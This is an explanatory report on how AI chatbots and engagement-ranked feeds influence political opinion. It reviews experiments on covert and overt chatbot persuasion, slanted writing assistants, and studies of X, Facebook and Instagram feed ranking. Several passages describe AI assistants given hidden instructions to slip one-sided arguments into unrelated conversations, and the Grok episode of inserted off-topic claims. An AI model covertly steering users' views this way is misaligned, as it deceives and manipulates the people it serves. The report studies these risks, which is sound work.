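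After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be near zero and is very unlikely to be large. The single overt conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one question, about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure, covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points.

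Weekly surveys over the eight weeks found no detectable effect at any point and no sign of one building up. Many people had expected repetition to give a chatbot used every day a major advantage in changing opinions, but it didn't appear to over this period.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and after five weeks just a third of that group had seen it mentioned. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see a mention, so they added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on its home screen. Even with these additions, which a company could also make, only 60% of the treated group had seen a mention by the end. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

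Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Some mentions didn't argue the intended side, so the researchers counted people who had received at least one argument that did. Among those who completed the final survey, assignment to the biased assistant raised the share who had received such an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD for people who received an argument. If everyone had received one, the effect would have roughly doubled but still been only about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. In this experiment, the weakness of the message mattered more than its rarity, although skeptics usually emphasize attention more.

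The messages were also short. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised UBI, the sentences about it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Hearing such remarks more often didn't seem to make them more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions didn't change more.

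Timing also favored the overt conversation, because people rated UBI immediately after it, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation suited to a remark about UBI in the 24 hours before that survey. Among them, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 SD, roughly two-fifths of the overt effect. The comparison is rough, since those people may have differed from the others, for instance by talking about money more often, but it suggests that some of the tenfold gap comes from opinions drifting back.

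Another possibility is that the hidden instructions were bad. The researchers had tested this in a smaller experiment during the first four weeks, in which they paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with the assistant. They instructed the assistant to present social media favorably to half of the participants and to give the rest a balanced view. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. The same approach can therefore work moderately well when someone other than the user chooses the topic.

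The team also tested both models in overt conversations about UBI with 1,000 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. DeepSeek shifted their views by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters recruited by email. The two tests differed in other ways, but people who regularly take part in studies may be easier to persuade than other voters. If so, laboratory results would be somewhat too high even for people who finish a conversation.

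### What the users noticed

The participants could not see the instructions, but some of them sensed that something was off. Compared with people who had the unmodified assistant, the treated group agreed more that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Willingness to keep using it fell by 0.11 standard deviations, more than three times the change in opinion about UBI.

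But the treated group trusted the assistant as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. The message count is weak evidence about customer loyalty, because the researchers were paying people to keep talking, whereas a subscriber who found the assistant preachy could cancel.

Persuasion was easier to notice when the chatbot argued openly. After the overt conversation, people were 1.55 SD more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them than after a neutral chat. Velez and colleagues also took 437 user messages that the assistant had answered by covertly introducing UBI, and generated a new reply to each under the overt instructions. A reward model trained on people's preferences scored the covert reply higher in 67% of the pairs. This suggests that open advocacy would conflict with training a chatbot to please users.

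For about a day in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Grok answers questions in public on X as well as in private, so anyone could see this happening. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish them in future. The headline of Zeynep Tufekci's New York Times column about it fairly described the day as "hilarious" and "terrifying". The change was so clumsy that it mostly drew attention to itself, so the episode is little guide to subtler changes, which might go unreported.

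### What the field experiment leaves out

Several features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual. Participants had to hold ten conversations a week to be paid, people tend to hold weak opinions on the issue, and the digest and suggested questions steered them toward economics. The researchers also had the assistant push each participant away from their existing view. A real company would presumably push all its users the same way, and those who already agreed could not shift much further.

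Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The team changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could use post-training to make its model more persuasive. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. The team also didn't measure how long the effect lasted, because it was so small that they canceled a planned follow-up.

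They also tested only one kind of covert influence, adding a remark to a conversation about something else. A chatbot could instead give a selective answer when a user asked about a policy. It would have fewer opportunities, but each would come when the user was interested and expecting information. The social media test was closer to this situation, and its effect was five times as large as the covert effect on views of UBI.

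### Paying people to talk politics

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to persuade people to open one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried this with real advertisements on Meta's platforms. One advertisement invited people to talk with a chatbot, and a second offered them $1 to do it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 102 sent at least one message and 73 (0.9%) sent at least two, the minimum for anything resembling a conversation.

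A news feature in *Science* brought the result to a wider audience in August 2026. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the feature, describes what is evidently the same test, run by Yale researchers, in which 73 of 8,000 people talked with the chatbot for at least two rounds. The test was done no later than spring 2025, when fewer people were used to talking with chatbots, so the response might be better today.

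Chen and colleagues used these responses to estimate each method's cost. In their survey experiment, support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants was still about 5 percentage points higher a month after a conversation, so they counted every 20 conversations as one persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter | Voters persuaded at full reach |
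|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Invitation on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 (shown to 130 million adults) |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 (all 110,000 US users) |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 (42 million viewers in a month) |

The comparison favors chatbots mainly because the researchers assumed that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked. The estimates went as high as 60%, and the median was 14%. The researchers also assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. They acknowledge both choices, and there are good reasons to expect advertisements to do poorly, since field studies usually find very small effects. But with the median estimate,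 each view would persuade 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007 voters, and a persuaded voter would cost about $7, so advertising would be several times cheaper than any of the chatbot methods.

The chatbots in those experiments were also older and less persuasive. In later tests by Chen and colleagues, newer models persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did, which would lower the cost of each persuaded voter. But better models wouldn't lead more people to accept an invitation to chat. If 0.9% of voters accepted and each moved by 12.9 points, the average across all voters would shift by just over a tenth of a point, even before the effect faded or the other side replied.

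### Looking for the effect in real campaigns

Tadepalli bases his doubts about AI persuasion partly on the November 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who lost badly, spent about 90% of that. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. He argues that if the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

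This is weak evidence about chatbots, because most of the laboratory studies tested conversations, not AI-generated videos. Also, if voters had been persuaded early in the campaign, the polls would already have reflected the change, so there would have been no late swing.

Tadepalli gives a more direct example, a campaign that used AI to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the people it contacted replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three people in every thousand contacted. The reply rate is close to what Chen and colleagues found on Meta, in a different medium and more than a year later. But those who stayed spent far more time with the chatbot than participants in experiments typically do. Reaching them might have been worthwhile in a small race if they were undecided, but people who will discuss politics with a machine for an hour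 are probably not typical undecided voters.

Tadepalli also looked at foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on groups using its models for propaganda covered five operations, which it rated on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. None scored above 2, meaning none had found a real audience. Some of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. More recently, an investigation by the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that these accounts changed anyone's mind, but he offers no measurement.

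A search like this is more likely to find clumsy operations than skillful ones, and OpenAI can report only on people who use its own models. The 2024 report also came before the models that have beaten expert persuaders. Still, several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Most people ignore a political chatbot that approaches them, just as they ignore canvassers and leaflets.

### When voters raise the subject themselves

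Users sometimes start political conversations with chatbots without being drawn in by an advertisement. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in late September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Velez and colleagues found a similar share of election conversations on their own platform, where 0.74% concerned the midterms. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

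The share of conversations that are about politics understates the share of people who have them. Someone who asks Claude a hundred questions in a month, one of them about a ballot measure, has had a political conversation even though only 1% of their questions were political. This may partly explain why Pew found 8% of adults using chatbots for election information even though such conversations were so rare.

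Political conversations with chatbots also become more common when a vote is near. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. These conversations are therefore most common when a change of opinion has the least time to fade before the vote. Field studies that average over an ordinary two months would miss this increase.

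Most people were looking for information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reaches the same conclusion, but it also uses Anthropic's data, so it isn't independent confirmation. It quotes a New York Times report from July about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures.

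Chatbots could plausibly have the most influence in those contests. Voters may know nothing about two candidates for a county judgeship, and a chatbot's summary could be most of what they learn before choosing. The double-digit shift in the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics was also on a ballot measure. Nobody has measured how much chatbots affected the smaller contests in 2026, which would require comparing voters who consulted one with similar voters who didn't.

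### Influence without instructions to persuade

Asking a chatbot for information can change a person's opinion even when nobody has told the chatbot to argue. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic, such as taxes, voting rules or how chatbots should behave, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers gave the models no side to argue and encouraged participants to treat them as discussion partners. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

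To judge whether such changes were good or bad, Hewitt and colleagues compared them with results from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organizers ask for participants' opinions before and after. The researchers used 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls. If deliberation had made people more favorable to a proposal, talking with a chatbot tended to do so too. People who had chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

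This is moderately reassuring because it suggests that chatbots not meant to persuade tend to move people in the same direction as hearing several sides would, rather than toward a view peculiar to the developer. But people may have moved in a similar direction for different reasons, and the benchmark depends on the quality of the deliberative polls used to create it.

In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after deliberation, but it was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Perhaps people soften toward the other party's position when they have to discuss it with someone who holds it, which they can't do in a private conversation with a machine.

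The six models, from six different companies, had very similar effects. If rival chatbots share a mistake or a slant, their effects would not cancel out, as those of rival campaigns may, and switching to another chatbot would give the user little protection.

Writing assistants raise a related problem because their suggestions become part of what the user says. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favor one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward. The slant was hidden, like that of the covert remarks about UBI, but this assistant didn't have to bring up the subject because users were already writing about it.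 People who accept a suggested sentence may come to see it as their own opinion. The experiment covered a single short task, so it can't show whether months of drafting emails with a slanted assistant would have a lasting effect.

Everyday advice from a chatbot can change what people do more than what they believe. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment on inflation with about 4,000 Americans. The researchers told some participants the actual rate of past inflation, let some use an AI assistant for up to five minutes, did both for others, and did neither for the rest. People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their understanding of economic concepts and their explanations of inflation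 hardly changed, so a survey that asked only what they believed about inflation would have found almost no influence.

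## Why feeds ranked by engagement show more negative content

A chatbot mostly answers on subjects its user has raised, but a feed shows posts before the user types anything. If many of those posts are hostile, the cause could be the ranking software, the users' tastes or the people who post, and a remedy aimed at the wrong one would do little.

### How ranking software scores a post

Ranking has four steps. The software gathers candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post, combines those predictions into one score, and sorts the posts by score. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

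score = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action, such as liking the post or replying to it. Each *w* is the weight the company has given that action. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, have negative weights.

Suppose a company weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10, and its software is comparing a calm post with a hostile one.

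| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.10 |
| Hostile | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.33 |

The hostile post scores more than three times as high, even though fewer people would like it and the formula has no term for hostility. It scores higher because it provokes people into replying, and the formula weights replies heavily.

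Most big platforms keep their weights private, but X published its own in August 2026, along with much of the code behind its For You feed (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code, the software collects a few thousand posts for each request, some from accounts the user follows and others that a model retrieves from the rest of the platform. An AI model then predicts dozens of actions for each post. The August weights were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report, so a reply had ten times the weight of a like, as in the example.

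The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a user will like or report a post, not counts of past likes and reports. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as some users concluded by dividing the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5). Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score.

Negative weights can still decide which post ranks higher. With X's August weights, the calm post scores 0.05 and the hostile one 0.165. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the code by a user named Mick, gives the August weight for tapping "not interested" as −43.2. The hostile post would lose its lead if the model predicted that one more reader in 375 would tap that button.

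After adding up the predictions, X adjusts the scores. For example, it multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and lowers those of repeated posts by the same author. It also adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post when its author and the user follow each other. A calm post by such an author would score 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 20 = 0.125, about the same as the hostile post if a stranger wrote it (0.165 × 0.75 = 0.124).

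Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the reason for the bonus in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response). Angry replies had led the software to show people more of the same. He said the bonus cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data. He also called it a 15-fold boost, whereas the published code raises the weight fourfold, from 5 to 20. His account is still useful evidence because he ran the product and blames a setting that the company chose.

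Outsiders can read X's code and run parts of it, but they can't check that X's servers use the same version.

### What people click on and share

The example assumes that hostile posts draw more replies. Researchers had evidence for something like this long before X published its weights, but they measured several kinds of content that are easy to confuse. News of an earthquake is negative but not hostile. A joke about a rival politician can be both hostile and cheerful, and a made-up cure for cancer is false but sounds like good news.

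Some of the best evidence on negative wording comes from Upworthy, a website known for click-bait, which used to show visitors different headlines for the same story to see which drew more clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* analyzed these tests and found that negative words attracted more readers. Since the story stayed the same, the wording must have made the difference. The tests compared headlines rather than feeds, so they show what attracts readers but not how ranking affects what they see. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found a similar pattern in what people share.

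If people post mostly cheerful things but react most to grim ones, a feed ranked by engagement will be more negative than the average post. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which drew on thousands of headline experiments, cites earlier findings that positive language is more common than negative language on Twitter, and that bad events hold attention better and leave stronger memories than good ones.

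*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed the words in 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organizations and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. Each word referring to the other political side, such as a politician's name or "leftist", was associated with about 67% more shares, compared with 14% for a negative word and 10% for moral-emotional language. Posts that mentioned only opponents got more than twice as many shares as posts that mentioned only the author's own side. Words about opponents also predicted more angry and laughing reactions, so some of the appeal is probably mockery.

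The researchers counted mentions of opponents, including those that weren't insulting. One of the most shared posts from a liberal news account simply announced, in capital letters, that President Trump had been impeached. The researchers also couldn't separate users' reactions from the effects of ranking, because Facebook's and Twitter's software had already influenced how many people saw each post.

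These word counts don't measure whether the content was true. Posts in a feed could become angrier without becoming less accurate, or less accurate without becoming angrier. Rathje and colleagues cite separate research in which false rumors spread farther and faster on Twitter than true ones, possibly because they aroused surprise and fear.

### The same users with and without ranking

Researchers measuring the effect of ranking have to control for which accounts people choose to follow, because someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, after many people had blamed YouTube's recommendations.

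Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two feeds for each user. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

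| What participants rated | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| The reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| The reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
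| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The most distinctive effect of ranking was on anger, which it increased about twice as much as sadness or anxiety. Readers also felt slightly happier after the ranked tweets. The software seems to have promoted strong emotion in general, and anger most of all.

Among political tweets, 52% of those in the chronological feed expressed anger, compared with 62% in the ranked feed. The share that expressed hostility toward opponents rose from 38% to 46%. Ranking therefore made anger about a fifth more common in political tweets, but most of the anger in the ranked feed would have appeared anyway, because it came from accounts that people had chosen to follow. Ranking also raised the share of political tweets that came from the reader's political opponents, from 11% to 16%.

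Participants might have read more anger into tweets they disagreed with, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results. The study still has limits, because its participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and it captured only the top of each feed at one time. Twitter also added tweets from accounts people didn't follow to the ranked feed, so the comparison measures the combined effect of adding those tweets and reordering tweets from accounts they did follow. Twitter's software did both, but a rule that only changed the order of posts might have a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

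### Whether feeds only give people what they want

A defender of engagement-based ranking can argue that people's behavior shows they prefer it. In Twitter's own experiments, users spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Economists often trust what people do over what they say, because people may give a researcher a respectable-sounding answer.

The ratings by Milli's participants only partly support this defense. Across all subjects, people wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones. For politics, they wanted the ranked tweets less, although the software had selected those tweets as the ones they would respond to. Their behavior and their stated wishes therefore differed on politics, the subject where ranking added the most anger.

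When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them, hostility fell, mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who say they are tired of hostility may mostly be tired of being its target, and the argument that feeds give people what they want is partly right.

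*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared two sets of article recommendations, one based on what people actually wanted to read and the other on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose articles from the first set, and enjoyed them more. But those who got the second set felt that their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. A company that measures only clicks could therefore choose the system its customers value less. However, people only reported being inclined to return, so a company would want to check whether they did.

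One reason for the gap is that people respond to a post for opposite reasons. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and the researchers used an LLM to classify which values each post expressed. Posts from accounts that participants followed matched their values moderately well (a correlation of 0.30), but the values that X's algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15).

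People's likes and reposts matched their values too, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies showed almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), as one would expect if people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of all likes, reposts and replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave them up to 27 times the weight of likes. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, told Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms mistake angry responses for "a kind of desire for more". The same article overstates the result by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which isn't true of likes and reposts.

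This explanation fits Bier's, but the evidence for it is thin. The records of activity on X covered 961 actions by 149 participants, so if 6.8% were replies, there were only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A mismatch of values can also occur without hostility. X's algorithm promoted posts about tradition and security and demoted posts about caring and protecting nature, which would conflict with many Democrats' values even if every post were polite. In a second study, the mismatch persisted for Democrats, while Republicans' values aligned very slightly with the algorithm's ranking.

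### How people write for the ranking

Publishers and politicians can see which of their posts spread, and they have good reasons to write more like them. Rathje and colleagues mention that BuzzFeed executives reportedly noticed that articles about group identity did well and began producing them for particular groups. Politicians may gain even more than publishers from attacking opponents. In the same study, each word about the other side was associated with 99% more shares for posts by members of Congress, compared with 41% more for posts by news organizations.

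Companies face a similar temptation when they set the weights. Facebook once changed its ranking to favor comments and reactions, hoping to bring people closer together, but posts about political opponents attracted especially many of both. According to a New York Times report cited by Rathje and colleagues, Facebook later found that posts users considered "bad for the world" drew more engagement. When it tested a ranking that showed fewer of them, engagement fell, and the company did not adopt that ranking.

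Publishing the ranking weights makes it easier to write posts that rank well. When Twitter released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warned that people could use it to game the system. After the August 2026 release, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, advised musicians and marketers on how native video and "reply loops" affect promotion. Mick reads each release with Claude's help and turns the changes into lists of what to post and avoid.

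X has tried to counter such advice by adding labels, in November 2026, for posts that appear to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, the software ignores predicted replies to a labeled post when it ranks the feed. Mick thinks this is probably in force but can't confirm it, because one switch isn't in the public code. By early December X had also changed the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72. Because the weight of a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, a "not interested" now offsets about 79 likes instead of 86.

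A label of this kind should work best on posts that openly ask for a response. It should work less well when a senator insults the other party, because the insult draws replies without asking for them, and those replies look like ordinary conversation.

If politicians have learned to write this way, their posts are angrier in a chronological feed too. People also follow accounts they find through the ranked feed, and those accounts then appear in their chronological feed. Milli and colleagues don't count either change as an effect of ranking in their comparison, so it could understate how much anger ranking has added over the years.

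## What ranked feeds do to users' opinions and their picture of other people

Ranked feeds show more anger and more attacks on political opponents than chronological ones, so reading them every day could plausibly change how people think. Two large experiments produced seemingly conflicting results. In 2020, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months and found no change in the political attitudes they measured. In 2023, another team found that people who turned on X's ranked feed moved toward conservative opinions within weeks.

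### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the earlier experiment during the US presidential campaign. It was part of a partnership between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. From late September to late December 2020, a randomly chosen group of volunteers saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the ranked feed.

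The change made a large difference to what people saw. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that on Facebook, uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The volunteers also spent much less time on the platforms, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Yet the researchers found no detectable difference between the groups in affective polarization, polarization on issues, knowledge about the election or turnout.

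Other experiments in the same partnership had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This reduced the political news they saw but had no detectable effect on their own polarization, how polarized they thought the country was, their trust in the media or their support for political violence. Another cut the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and none of eight attitude measures changed.

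One criticism is that the control group may not have seen Facebook's usual ranked feed. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. But Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would normally have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough because the changes came partway through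 the experiment and a surge of election rumors may have hidden part of their effect.

The criticism weakens claims about what ranking normally shows people more than it weakens the finding on attitudes. The chronological feed differed greatly even from an unusually clean ranked feed, yet people's attitudes didn't change. Two effects may have canceled each other out, since the chronological feed was more polite but less reliable.

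Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin professor who monitored the partnership's independence, concluded that Meta had influenced the research agenda, though he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Facebook has since changed its ranking, making news less visible, according to the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), so the feed that the academics tested no longer exists.

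### Turning the ranking on at X

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X users without the company's help. X lets users choose between a ranked feed, called For You, and a chronological one, called Following. The researchers recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. The 4,965 people who finished the study spent an average of seven weeks on their assigned feed in the summer of 2023. About 85% said they kept to it always or most of the time.

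Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning ranking on for some people and off for others.

| Opinion at the end (%) | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans emphasize | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
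| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, turning the ranking on raised the priority they gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Zelensky, Ukraine's president. Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on these opinions. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization.

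The individual estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the Zelensky result runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points, and the other two start just below one point. A survey with many questions will also turn up a few differences by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), a shift that chance would rarely produce. Turning the ranking off moved the same index by 0.02 SD, which was indistinguishable from zero even though that comparison included three times as many people.

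The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small for this to be more than a strong hint.

An effect of 0.12 SD is small, but it is more than three times what Velez and colleagues found for covert remarks by a chatbot. The two studies covered different issues, so the comparison is rough. The feed had far more opportunities to influence people, because about half its posts were political, whereas the chatbot seldom had a chance to make such remarks.

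### What X's ranking promoted

Nearly 800 participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, chronological and ranked. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the liberal share rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The largest political change was in posts by news organizations, which fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The experiment can't show which of these changes moved the opinions of people who turned the ranking on.

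Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the conservative tilt could be a by-product of ranking by engagement. If he is right, nobody at X had to intend it. He told Science Media Centre Spain, for *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), that the same kind of ranking could favor other political views in other countries, depending on what people there post and whom they follow. Elon Musk had bought the company the autumn before the experiment, but his ownership may not explain the tilt. Earlier research had found that Twitter's ranking favored right-wing content before he owned it, and he did not endorse Trump until a year after the experiment.

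### Why turning it off didn't reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. Suppose a man who reads X chronologically turns on the ranked feed and sees posts by an activist he has never heard of. If he likes them and follows the activist, he will still see the activist's posts after he turns the ranking off. Someone who had used the ranked feed for years before the experiment had already followed many accounts this way, so turning it off leaves much of its influence in place.

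Several findings fit this explanation. People who turned the ranking on became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, and the increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. The extension also recorded the chronological feeds of people who turned the ranking on, and these contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who turned the ranking off did not detectably change the kinds of accounts they followed.

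The opinions in the table follow the same pattern. People who switched to the ranked feed and people who had just left it both ended up with opinions close to those of people who had used it all along. Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed held different opinions. We would expect this if the ranking has most of its effect early and the effect then lasts.

The explanation also fits what happens when people leave a platform completely, since they stop seeing the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced users' political polarization. The evidence from 2020 is weaker. Researchers paid some Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. This seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in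 advance.

New follows probably explain only part of the change in opinion. The increase in people following conservative accounts was only half as large as the shift in views of Zelensky, so some people must have changed their minds without following a new conservative account. They may have learned something from a recommended post and kept the resulting opinion. To test how long the effect lasts, researchers would have to turn the ranking on for a group of people and later turn it off for the same group, which this experiment didn't do.

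The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also be unusual. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but it can't rule out differences in personality. Someone who changes a default setting may react differently to what they read. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, notes in the same Science Media Centre Spain article that the study includes only regular users of X and can't show how the ranking affects new users.

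### How far the Meta and X experiments disagree

The two studies agree wherever they tested the same thing. Both turned the ranking off and found no detectable change in political attitudes, and neither found an effect on affective polarization. Guess and colleagues didn't test turning the ranking on for people who had been reading a chronological feed, which was the only change that affected users' opinions in the X study.

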